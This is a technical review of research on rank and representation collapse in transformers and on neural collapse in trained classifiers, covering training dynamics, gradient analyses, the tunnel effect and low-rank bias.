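Many transformers, even shallow ones, go through a short collapse early in training. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. At initialisation, the representations at different output positions were not aligned. Soon after training began, their average cosine similarity rose to about 0.95, while the loss hardly moved and the model mostly repeated the same output token. The similarity fell again as attention learned which two inputs each output depends on. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention to those inputs by ten from the first training step, the similarity peaked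 at only about 0.6 and the model learned sooner.

They found the same pattern in Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of language models with public training checkpoints. They let each model generate eight tokens and compared the last-layer representations. In four Pythia models, the average cosine similarity started between 0.4 and 0.65 and passed 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Many of the early outputs were a single repeated token, which would make the representations similar anyway, but the results barely changed when the models sampled tokens at random.

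The representations of different inputs also converge for a while during training. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effective rank of last-token representations across many texts in the same two model families. The rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still rising, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again while the models kept improving at question answering. The directions that dominate this measure may matter little for the output. Removing the ten largest directions from OLMo-2 7B left its accuracy on science questions at 0.97, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 0.16.

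The evidence on fully trained models is mixed. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes a partial collapse in GPT-2 and in vision transformers, where many tokens have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other but others stay distinct. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that tokens become more aligned in the late layers of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. But *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024) found pre-trained models in which tokens do not converge and rank does not collapse.

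### Why post-norm models stay collapsed

Some training runs collapse and never recover. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, explain this for post-norm models in two stages. They measure the similarity of $n$ tokens by

$$t=\frac{\lVert \Pi X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2},$$

where $\Pi$ replaces every token with the mean of all tokens. The value is 1 if all tokens are identical and $1/n$ if they have equal length and are at right angles.

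The first stage is already present at initialisation, when causal attention gives each token roughly the average of all tokens up to that point. Assuming that all pairs of tokens are equally correlated, Wang and colleagues derived how much one attention block raises $t$. For long sequences, and $t$ well above $1/n$, their formula simplifies to

$$\frac{t'}{1-t'}\approx(1+s)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $s$ is the squared size of the value matrix's contribution relative to the residual stream. In a post-norm model with standard starting weights, $s$ is 1/9 in every layer, because normalisation keeps returning the stream to the same length. Over 48 layers, the ratio $t/(1-t)$ then grows by a factor of about 157. In a pre-norm model, $s$ shrinks with depth, so similarity grows more slowly. The feedforward blocks in this analysis use SwiGLU, a gated function common in current models, and they lower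 the similarity slightly, whereas ReLU blocks raise it. Subtracting the uniform average from attention removed most of the growth in a 48-layer network.

The second stage concerns the gradient that could pull the tokens apart again. Wang and colleagues proved that if all tokens are identical, passing backwards through one block and its normalisation multiplies the size of the gradient by at most

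$$c=g\,\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Here $y$ is a token's vector just before normalisation, $d$ is its width, and $g$ is the factor by which the block and its skip connection change the gradient. If $y$ grows long enough, $c$ falls below 1. A 48-layer model has 96 such steps, so if $c$ were 0.9 at each, only 0.004 per cent of the gradient would reach the first layer. Pre-norm avoids this particular problem because its skip path carries the gradient around the normalisation.

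Wang and colleagues tested the account on 48-layer models with about 180 million parameters. At a maximum learning rate of $6\times10^{-4}$, the model trained normally for 40,000 steps. At $8\times10^{-4}$, loss and token similarity jumped at around step 2,644. Within ten steps, the gradients in the early layers fell by orders of magnitude, while those in the later layers changed much less. But most of the measured values of $c$ fell below 1 only after the jump had begun. Shrinking gradients are therefore a better explanation of why the collapse lasts than of why it starts, and Wang and colleagues say they do not know what triggers the jump.

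The loss after a collapse is predictable. If every position has the same representation, the model must make the same prediction everywhere, and its loss is lowest when it gives each token a probability equal to that token's overall frequency. Wang and colleagues trained models on the full data, one batch or one sequence, and in each case the collapsed runs settled close to this lowest loss.

### Preventing the collapse with KiteNorm

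Trochelmann and colleagues linked the shrinking gradient to the variance of the entries in each token's vector. They proved that layer normalisation multiplies the size of a gradient by at most $\gamma/\sigma$, where $\gamma$ is the largest absolute value among the learned scales and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the vector's entries. In a 12-layer post-norm model trained at a very high learning rate, this variance grew as the tokens became aligned, but it is unclear whether one change caused the other.

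The KiteNorm method limits the variance in a post-norm model with $L$ layers. It multiplies each block's output by $1/(2L)$ and adds a penalty to the loss whenever the variance exceeds 1. It also normalises each block's input separately. In the 12-layer model, a small enough multiplier let aligned tokens separate again before the run diverged. The multiplier alone did not prevent later instability. A 96-layer model trained at a high learning rate diverged without the penalty but stayed stable with it.

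Trochelmann and colleagues also compared 48-layer models by perplexity, the exponential of the loss, with each method at its best learning rate. KiteNorm reached 19.1, standard pre-norm 20.2 and plain post-norm 24.8. Their largest models had 1.3 billion parameters. They also observed rank collapse in peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of each block but leaves the skip path uninterrupted. At a high learning rate, the tokens aligned in nearly every layer after the first, so an uninterrupted skip path does not always prevent collapse.

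### When the weights collapse instead

The term "rank collapse" can also refer to weight matrices. Chen and Luo (2025), in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, analysed a one-layer transformer that learns to separate two classes from very small starting weights. Attention is nearly uniform at first, so the output depends on the average of the tokens. The value and feedforward weights grow, while the query and key weights barely change. Under a condition their experiments soon satisfied, they proved that the value matrix undergoes what they call condensation, aligning with a single direction given by the difference between the summed tokens of the two classes.

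Once the other weights have settled, the query and key matrices follow

$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt}=FW_K,\qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt}=F^{\top}W_Q,$$

where $F$ is a nearly constant matrix that depends on the data and the other weights. The components along the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of $F$ grow as $e^{\sigma_1t}$, and those along the next one only as $e^{\sigma_2t}$. If $\sigma_1$ is strictly larger, both matrices approach rank one relative to their own size. Chen and Luo saw the two stages in a one-layer model with synthetic data, and in a two-layer model without layer normalisation trained on WikiText, a standard language-modelling dataset.

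In this collapse, attention scores come to depend on one direction in each token's vector, but the tokens can still differ in all other directions. That direction comes from the training data, so the collapse is closer to feature learning than to degenerate convergence.

Low-rank weights do not necessarily hurt performance. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes a small OLMo model in which the effective rank of the weights gradually fell by a large amount with no increase in loss. In a Pythia model of the same size, a sudden drop in effective rank coincided with an increase in loss. *MSign* (2026) reports that a fall in stable rank precedes and causes exploding gradients in language models, and proposes an optimiser that restores stable rank.

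### Trying to repair a collapsed network

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, asked whether a transformer can recover once its tokens have collapsed. They trained pre-norm models of 12 and 24 layers with the update

$$x\leftarrow a\,x+F(\mathrm{LN}(x)),$$

where $F$ is an attention or feedforward block and $a$ is the skip scale. It stayed at 1 for the first 1,500 steps, and they then lowered it to 0.02 over the next 1,500. They tracked the stable rank of the tokens in the last block after subtracting their mean. It is close to 8 in a healthy network, and they counted a network as collapsed below 1.5 and as recovered at half the healthy value. Because they removed the mean, a value near 1 indicates that the remaining differences between tokens lie almost entirely along one line.

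They saved 18 networks after their collapse had settled, eight in the main study and ten in a replication. None recovered during 4,000 further training steps without treatment. In the main study, the collapsed networks had a loss of 7.55 to 7.63 nats (units of the natural logarithm), 1.73 to 1.94 nats above healthy networks trained on the same data. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency would have a loss of 7.64 nats, so the collapsed networks made almost no use of context.

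Hofmann and Mäder then added terms to the loss that reward a higher rank. With $Q=\sqrt{\text{stable rank}-1}$ and $Q_0$ for its healthy value, the two main ones were

$$1-\frac{Q^2}{d-1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max(0,\;Q_0-Q).$$

The gradient of the first term, the penalty, vanishes as $Q$ approaches zero, where it is most needed, while that of the second, the hinge, does not. With respect to the weights, the hinge's gradient was about 9 per cent as large as that of the ordinary loss, and the penalty's was about 0.3 per cent. Neither term restored the rank in any network, nor did a term that penalised the cosine between tokens. The hinge failed even at ten times its usual strength and without a cap on gradient size.

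They found the reason by measuring the gradients block by block. The table gives the size of the gradient on the attention weights. In a healthy network, the ordinary loss produces a gradient of about 0.07 per block.

| Collapsed network | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, ordinary loss | $10^{-8}$ | 0.008 |
| 24 layers, ordinary loss | $2\times10^{-11}$ | 0.005 |
| 12 layers, hinge | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

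Almost all of the ordinary gradient went to the value matrices. The query and key weights, which would have to change for attention to stop averaging, received less than $10^{-6}$ in every block of 17 of the 18 networks, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 in healthy ones. Noci and colleagues derived this vanishing gradient for networks at initialisation, and these measurements show it after training has begun.

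The hinge had the opposite problem, with a gradient that was large near the input, where tokens still differed, and very small near the output, where the collapse was complete. By the end of these runs, the stable rank had reached 8 to 9 in the first block but only 1.6 to 2.7 in the middle block. KiteNorm's penalty also works through the loss, but it acts before a collapse has become established, which may be why it can help.

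### Restoring the skip connection

Raising the skip scale again restored the networks' rank, which the loss terms had failed to do. When Hofmann and Mäder returned the scale gradually to 1, all 18 networks recovered. When they set it to 1 in a single step, the gradient on the query and key weights rose by a factor of at least about $10^7$ in every block before any weight had changed. Most networks were still below the recovery threshold at that moment, so they needed further training to recover.

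The networks had collapsed at a skip scale of 0.02 to 0.03 but needed a much larger one to recover. When Hofmann and Mäder gradually raised the scale again, the 12-layer networks recovered at scales between 0.25 and 1, and the 24-layer networks only at 1. Some of this gap could have come from the time that passes during a gradual increase, so they also switched the skip scale of the main-study networks directly to fixed values. Two of eight recovered at 0.1, where every network had still been healthy when the scale was being lowered. Seven recovered at 0.3 and all eight at 0.6.

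Recovery became harder the longer a network stayed collapsed. Of the ten 24-layer networks, eight recovered when the scale was changed to 0.3 immediately, but none did after 500 or more extra steps in the collapsed state. The 12-layer networks recovered more slowly the longer they had been collapsed, and some did not recover at all. Hofmann and Mäder could not identify what had changed during the extra steps. They did not test returning the scale to 1 after a delay.

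All 42 networks that regained their rank after a change of skip scale still finished with a loss 0.21 to 0.56 nats above that of a healthy network at the same step. The median gap was 0.44 nats, which corresponds to a perplexity about 55 per cent higher. Part of the gap may reflect the training time lost during the collapse. But the stable rank had recovered while the model's predictions were still clearly worse, so a researcher needs to check the loss as well.

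A temporary increase in the learning rate can also collapse the rank, even with the skip connection intact. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 updates in eight healthy 24-layer networks. The rank fell below 1.5 within ten updates, but the query and key gradients stayed between about $2\times10^{-4}$ and $7\times10^{-4}$. All eight networks regained their rank without intervention after 1,110 to 3,540 steps, but their final loss was still 0.86 to 1.04 nats above that of copies trained without the increase. With a multiplier of 32, no network reached the recovery threshold within 4,000 steps, although the rank was rising in all of them.

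The contrast supports the idea that recovery depends on whether gradients reach the query and key weights. However, the gradient measurement predicted recovery no better than the loss did. Among the eight networks that recovered from the milder burst, the size of the gradient measurement was almost unrelated to the speed of recovery, while networks with a larger excess loss tended to recover more slowly.

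These models had only 9 to 11 million parameters and were trained on a single stream of web text. Their lasting collapse was induced by reducing the skip connections to 2 per cent, which does not happen in ordinary models. With the skip connections intact, neither strong weight decay nor larger starting weights caused a collapse. The experiments show how a collapsed network can behave, but not how often large models collapse or whether they would be equally hard to repair.

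For interpretability, the vanishing gradients may matter as much as the low rank. In both the post-norm runs and the models with a weakened skip connection, the gradient was smallest in the layers nearest the input. The tokens there can still be distinct, so a probe or sparse autoencoder might find clear structure that the network learned before the collapse and has hardly updated since. This is an inference, because neither study compared features across checkpoints. These layers may still be changing, because both studies used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales updates by the recent size of the gradient, so small gradients can still move the weights. Running the same analysis on a checkpoint from before the collapse would show how much of the structure was already there.

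## How trained classifiers merge inputs of the same class

The collapses in the previous sections came mostly from random weights or from training that went wrong. Image classifiers that train well also lose distinctions between inputs of the same class, but doing so lowers their training loss.

### The four properties of neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training classifiers that already labelled virtually every training image correctly. The loss can still fall during this terminal phase, because the network can assign the right class a higher probability. As training continued, the last-layer representations settled into a rigid pattern, which Papyan et al. named neural collapse.

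Let $h_{i,c}$ be the last-layer representation of the $i$-th training image of class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean of all images. With $C$ classes of equal size, two covariance matrices describe the spread within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W=\operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\operatorname{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top .$$

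Neural collapse consists of four properties, which the network approaches as training continues:

1. Variability collapse (NC1): $\Sigma_W\to 0$, so all training images of a class converge on their class mean.
2. Equal spacing (NC2): the centred class means $\mu_c-\mu_G$ approach the same length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches $-1/(C-1)$.
3. Self-duality (NC3): the final classifier has one weight vector per class, and these vectors align with the centred class means, up to a common scale.
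4. Nearest class centre (NC4): the network assigns each input to the class with the closest mean.

The cosine in NC2 is the lowest that every pair among $C$ vectors can share. If $C$ unit vectors have the same pairwise cosine $\rho$, the squared length of their sum is $C+C(C-1)\rho$. This cannot be negative, so $\rho\ge-1/(C-1)$. At this minimum, three class means are 120 degrees apart, and ten are about 96 degrees apart.

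Papyan and colleagues proved that the last two properties follow from the first two if the classifier's weights are optimal for the representations. Let $M$ be the matrix whose columns are the centred class means. For a squared-error loss, the best weights are

$$W=\tfrac1C\,M^\top(\Sigma_W+\Sigma_B)^{\dagger},$$

where $\dagger$ stands for the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is nonzero and ignores the others. With $\Sigma_W=0$ and $\Sigma_B=MM^\top/C$, this reduces to $W=M^\dagger$. Equal spacing makes all nonzero singular values of $M$ equal, so $M^\dagger$ is a multiple of $M^\top$, which is NC3. Because the centred means all have the same length, the class with the largest score is also the one with the nearest mean. A similar proof covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

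They trained 480 models, covering seven image datasets, three families of convolutional networks and a range of learning rates. In the 21 combinations of dataset and network that they analysed, the measures of all four properties moved towards their limits. Test accuracy rose during the terminal phase in 18 of the 21, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, most clearly for one of the ImageNet models, from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent.

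### What the usual measure leaves out

To measure variability collapse, Papyan and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac1C\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

This compares the spread within classes to the spread between them, and a value near zero indicates collapse. Other researchers use the simpler ratio $\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_W/\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_B$, and the two can disagree completely. Suppose two classes have means $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and their images vary only along the second axis, with variance 1. Then

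$$\Sigma_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The measure with the pseudoinverse is exactly 0, while the ratio of traces is 1. The pseudoinverse removes every direction in which the class means do not differ. The means of ten classes differ in at most nine independent directions, so in a layer with 512 dimensions the measure excludes variation in at least 503. A low value shows that images of the same class have similar features along the directions that separate the classes. The images may still differ in other directions, and a probe could detect those differences.

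### Why merging lowers the loss

Most theoretical explanations use the unconstrained features model, which treats the last-layer representations as free variables. The rest of the network disappears from the problem, on the assumption that it is flexible enough to place each training image anywhere. For fixed classifier weights $W$, the best representation of an image with label $y_c$ is then the $h$ that minimises

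$$\ell(Wh,\,y_c)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the second term penalises long vectors. Every image of class $c$ has the same label and therefore exactly the same problem to solve. With the usual losses the expression is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum, and all images of the class end up there. The breed of a dog or the background of a photograph cannot reduce the loss once the label is fixed, so in this model any difference between two dogs is a deviation from the optimum.

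Optimising $W$ as well gives the other properties. *Are all layers created equal* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhu, 2025) cites proofs for several common losses. These proofs require the representation to have at least as many dimensions as there are classes.

### New images collapse less

The argument applies only to images the network trained on. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) therefore measured collapse separately on training and test images, using the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. For a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network with skip connections) trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the ratio approached zero on the training images but not on the test images. The test images did not collapse in any combination of dataset and architecture they tested, and the training images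 did not always collapse fully.

Collapse on training images and collapse on test images can also change in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the variance ratio at the end of training rose for training images and fell for test images. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further, arguing in its discussion that measurements of deep networks, and of a visual area of the brain, do not support collapse to a single point per class. A researcher looking for structure within a class should therefore find more of it in held-out images than in the training set.

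Complete collapse would make a representation useless for finer distinctions. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, animals and objects. If every input ends up at one of two points, a classifier that uses only these points can identify at most two of the ten classes correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 20 per cent.

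They tested a milder version by training a ResNet-18 to distinguish two groups of four classes each and saving it at several stages. They then retrained each saved network to distinguish all eight classes. The more a network's representations of its training images had collapsed, the lower its accuracy after retraining. This shows that a more collapsed network was a worse starting point, but not that it had lost the distinctions between classes within a group, because all the weights could change during retraining.

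### Which layers do the compressing

Researchers first observed neural collapse in the last layer, but earlier layers also bring images of the same class closer together. Researchers agree that collapse generally increases with depth but disagree about how much each layer contributes.

He and Su proposed a law of data separation, according to which every layer reduces the within-class spread, relative to the between-class spread, by about the same factor:

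$$D_l\approx\rho^{\,l}D_0,\qquad D_l=\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W^{\,l}(\Sigma_B^{\,l})^{\dagger}\big),\qquad 0<\rho<1 .$$

Here $l$ is the number of layers the data have passed through. The values lie on a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each layer reduces them by the same factor. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives some theoretical support for this, deriving a decay at least this fast for the ratio of traces in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions.

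In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured three networks with 6 to 18 layers on five image datasets. Almost all of the reduction in within-class spread took place in the earlier layers, while the angles between class means kept growing through the full depth. On simple datasets such as handwritten digits, assigning each training image to the nearest class mean at an early layer already reproduced the network's final decision. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two matched only in the final layers, and training did not reduce the within-class spread significantly.

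Zhou and colleagues found almost the opposite in larger models, including ResNets of up to 152 layers and vision transformers. Later layers compressed the classes faster than earlier ones. In deep ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the spread fell at first, hardly changed through the middle layers, and fell again near the end. Adding layers mostly lengthened this plateau. On CIFAR-10, ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers were all about 95.6 per cent accurate, compared with 94.7 per cent for 18 layers. The 18-layer network, however, roughly followed He and Su's constant factor.

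Part of the disagreement may come from whether the studies use a linear or a logarithmic scale. If each of ten layers halves the spread, the first three remove 87.5 per cent of the original spread, even though all ten contribute equally on a logarithmic scale. The studies also use different measures. Parker and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, while Zhou and colleagues divide the variance of each pair of classes by the squared distance between their means. Neither difference would explain a plateau followed by a renewed fall. The constant factor therefore seems to be an approximation that holds for networks whose depth suits the task and breaks down when a network has many more layers than it needs.

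Collapse may also spread from later layers to earlier ones during training. In a small fully connected network trained on 1,000 handwritten digits, Hui and colleagues saw the last hidden layer collapse first and most strongly, then the one before it. They present this as a preliminary result from one experiment.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk and colleagues studied the same process by measuring how early a linear probe can recover the class. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs (plain convolutional networks) and ResNets on small photographs, then trained a probe on every layer. They found the first layer where the probe reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy, and called the layers before it the extractor and the layers from it onward the tunnel.

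| Network | Training data | Classes | Tunnel begins at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 100 | 29 |

In VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 already reached 98 per cent of the final accuracy. In later layers, the representations of images in each class moved closer together and the class means moved apart. The numerical rank fell to about ten, the number of classes. Neural collapse predicts this, since ten class means span at most nine dimensions once their average is subtracted. The fall in rank appeared within the first 75 training steps and lasted until the end of training.

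The compression made classes outside the training data harder to distinguish with a probe. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then used probes on their layers to classify images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that were not in the training data. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the numerical rank.

In fully connected networks of different depths, the tunnel always began at the fourth layer, so additional layers made it longer without adding useful processing. Training on fewer classes also lengthened the tunnel, but tripling the size of the training set while keeping the same number of classes did not. Shorter VGG networks trained from scratch performed about as well as the original, as long as they had at least as many layers as its extractor.

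### When the tunnel disappears

These experiments used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, and most involved ten classes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect extends beyond these conditions. They trained 8,604 probes and 64 networks, most of the networks on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used eight other datasets to test transfer to new classes.

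They also defined the tunnel differently. For each new dataset, they compared the probe on the last layer before the output with the best probe on any layer:

$$r=100\times\frac{\text{accuracy at the last layer before the output}}{\text{accuracy at the best layer}} .$$

A tunnel is strong if $r$, averaged over the new datasets, is below 80 per cent, and negligible if it is at least 95 per cent. Of the networks tested, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible. The layer where a tunnel starts also depends on how the tunnel is defined. In a 17-layer VGG, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the original classes reached 95 per cent of its final accuracy only at layer 14.

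The counts do not say how common tunnels are in practice, because Harun and colleagues chose the networks to compare training conditions. Half of them, for instance, trained without augmentation, the standard practice of randomly cropping and flipping images. The comparisons between conditions are more informative:

| Change in training or design | Average $r$ before | Average $r$ after |
|---|---|---|
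| Adding augmentation | 64% | 78% |
| Increasing a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89% | 69% |
| Shrinking the image later in a VGG | 65% | 84% |

The number of classes had the largest effect on $r$. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, increasing the number of classes from 10 to 100 greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference. Neural collapse may explain this. If features collapse fully to equally spaced class means, 10 classes leave nine directions for describing an image and 100 classes leave 99, more of which are likely to be useful for a new dataset. A network separating 100 classes also has to keep distinctions that a ten-class network can discard.

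Augmentation increases the variety of images within each class, which makes them harder to merge. Higher resolution also helped, but less consistently. Going from 32 to 64 pixels a side did not change $r$ significantly, while going to 224 had a small but significant effect. Harun and colleagues had expected larger images to lead the network to build features in more stages, but they did not test that mechanism directly.

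They then examined eight widely used models trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including vision transformers. Only the two ResNet-50 models had a tunnel, and it was weak. They now hypothesize that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until no tunnel remains. The deeper VGG lost more, which partly supports Masarczyk and colleagues, but the results from the pretrained models show that great depth alone does not produce a tunnel. A researcher therefore cannot assume that the later layers of a standard ImageNet model are useless for other classes.

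### Is this feature learning?

The collapse depends on the labels, so training clearly causes it. It is less clear whether the later layers learn anything specific to the task.

Masarczyk and colleagues argued that the tunnel, the later layers of a network, is not specific to the task it was trained on. They trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the extractor (the earlier layers) and the tunnel after each task. On the first task, the first extractor reached 92.0 per cent accuracy with the first tunnel and 92.5 per cent with the second. The tunnel seemed to tighten whatever clusters it received. It still needs some kind of training, because resetting it to its starting weights had badly damaged a trained network.

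Harun and colleagues repeated the exchange with a ResNet-18 and two tasks of 50 ImageNet classes each. Inserting the second tunnel reduced accuracy on the first task from 64.0 to 37.6 per cent with images of 32 pixels a side, and from 74.4 to 54.3 per cent with larger images. In this experiment, the later layers had learned something specific to their task. A generic compressor may be enough for five well-separated clusters but not for 50.

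According to Harun and colleagues, Rangamani and colleagues (2023) also found that layers that have already collapsed need no further learning. Both Rangamani's study and the original tunnel experiments used small images and few classes.

Another objection is that collapse shows only that a network has fitted its labels. The unconstrained features model leaves out the content of the images, so it predicts the same collapse for random labels. Hui and colleagues point out that a network can collapse perfectly on its training set and give random answers on everything else. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with some labels replaced at random and found that the deeper layers, which compress most, were also the most prone to memorising the random labels. If feature learning means a change that training caused and the output depends on, compression of memorised labels still qualifies, but it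 does not show whether the features apply to new images.

### An account based on gradients

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, try to explain the collapse from what the network learns about its data. For a predictor $f$ with one output per class and $N$ training inputs, the average gradient outer product is

$$G=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial x}^{\!\top}.$$

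Each derivative measures how the outputs respond to small changes in the input, so $G$ is large in directions that affect the prediction and small in directions that do not. Multiplying the data by $G$ stretches it along the directions that affect the prediction, relative to the others.

A linear predictor makes the connection to collapse explicit. Suppose $f(x)=\beta^\top x$ fits every training label exactly, so that $\beta^\top x=y$. Its derivative is $\beta$ everywhere, which gives $G=\beta\beta^\top$, and

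$$Gx=\beta\beta^\top x=\beta y .$$

The result depends only on the label, so all inputs of a class land on one point after a single multiplication.

Beaglehole and colleagues then studied Deep RFM, a method that builds a deep network without training its layers in the usual way. At each layer, it fits a predictor to the current representations, multiplies those representations by the square root of $G$ and applies a random nonlinear map. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, the representations collapsed almost perfectly after 18 layers. The multiplication by $\sqrt G$ caused all of the collapse, and the random maps slightly reversed it. These results show that the gradients of a fitted predictor are enough to produce neural collapse.

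It is harder to establish whether ordinary networks collapse for the same reason. Any weight matrix can be written as $W=USV^\top$, where $V^\top$ rotates the input, $S$ stretches or shrinks each direction, and $U$ rotates the result. Beaglehole and colleagues measured the ratio of within-class to between-class variance after $SV^\top$, and again after $U$ and the nonlinear function. Most of the reduction in this ratio came from $SV^\top$, which is determined by $W^\top W$. Earlier work had found that $W^\top W$ resembles the $G$ of the same layer. In their networks, the average correlation between $W^\top W$ and $G$ was 0.74, whereas random directions would give at most about 0.04.

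The argument therefore rests on a strong but imperfect correlation, and it applies mainly to networks with small starting weights, where the resemblance is most reliable. In these networks, the class means became equally spaced only in the last layer. The evidence supports the view that the learned weights do the compressing, by shrinking directions that don't affect the output, but it doesn't show that $G$ causes the weights to take this form.

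### Solutions with fewer directions than classes

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) proved in *Neural Collapse versus Low-Rank Bias* that neural collapse is often not the best possible arrangement across all late layers, which weakens the case for treating a rank near the number of classes as a natural sign of it. They extended the unconstrained features model to several nonlinear layers, with weight decay, the penalty on squared weights that most training uses. With four or more layers and at least six classes, or three layers and at least ten classes, some solutions have a lower loss and a much lower rank than neural collapse.

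The reason is that weight decay across many layers acts almost like a charge per direction. Suppose $L$ matrices multiply together to scale one direction by $s$. The cheapest way is for each to scale it by $s^{1/L}$, at a total cost of

$$L\,s^{2/L}.$$

Scaling a direction by 100 instead of 1 makes the penalty on the weights 100 times as large with two matrices, but only 2.5 times as large with ten. In a deep network, using a direction strongly therefore adds little more to the penalty than using it weakly, and the penalty is lowest when the network uses few directions.

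For ten classes, the solution needs only five directions in the intermediate layers. There are ten ways to choose two of five directions, so each class can have its own pair. The means of two classes have a cosine of 0.5 if the classes share a direction and 0 if they share none. Just before the classifier, a ReLU restores the rank to ten so that the network can separate all the classes. For $C$ classes, the intermediate rank grows like $\sqrt C$ instead of $C$.

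Within-class variability is still zero at the last layer in every optimal solution, so the images of a class still merge, but the arrangement of the class means changes. A direction in such a layer would belong to several classes at once, and a researcher could mistake it for a concept those classes share. In this model the images are free variables with no content, so the sharing reflects only the penalty on the weights.

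Súkeník and colleagues also found low-rank solutions in trained networks. They attached five fully connected layers to a 20-layer ResNet and trained it with strong weight decay. The rank of the class means in the third of these layers was 8 to 9 on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on handwritten digits, instead of 10. Training on the digits sometimes reached the five-direction solution. With weaker weight decay or wider layers, gradient descent more often found ordinary neural collapse, even though that solution had a higher loss. The rank of a late layer therefore depends on training settings as well as the number of classes.

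The collapse of representations can in turn lower the rank of the weights. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, start from the fact that weight decay and the loss gradient must balance once training has settled. With $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay, each weight matrix then equals $-1/\lambda$ times the gradient of the loss. A single input contributes a gradient of rank at most one, so if all inputs have merged into $K$ points at some layer, later weight matrices have rank at most $K$. For incomplete collapse, they proved that

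$$\min_{\operatorname{rank}Z\le K}\lVert W_l-Z\rVert\;\le\;\frac{A}{\lambda}\,V_{K,j}\qquad\text{for every earlier layer } j<l .$$

$V_{K,j}$ is the average squared distance of the inputs at layer $j$ from the nearest of $K$ cluster centres, counting their labels as extra coordinates. $A$ depends on how sharply the gradient varies between inputs. With weak weight decay, the bound may be too loose to be very informative.

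Complete within-class collapse in all intermediate layers provably minimises the penalty on the weights, under some constraints on the architecture. A continuous path connects almost any network that fits its training data to such a solution, and the loss never rises along it. The proof does not show that gradient descent follows this path.

### Next tokens as classes

A language model is also a classifier, since it predicts which token comes next. Each token in its vocabulary is a class, so all contexts that continue with "Paris" belong to the same class. Exact neural collapse is impossible in most language models because equal spacing of $C$ class means requires at least $C-1$ dimensions. A vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, and the representations have far fewer dimensions than that. The proofs that Zhou and colleagues cite for very large numbers of classes therefore concern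 generalised versions of the neural collapse properties.

More fundamentally, variability collapse also fails because the same context can continue with different tokens in different documents. The network gives that context a single representation, which cannot equal two class means at once. Large models are also often trained on each text only once, and Hui and colleagues note that networks trained for less than one full pass over their data do not reach collapse on the training set.

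Partial collapse may still occur. Wu and Papyan reported in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) that language models move closer to the collapse properties as they get larger and train for longer, and that this is associated with better generalisation.

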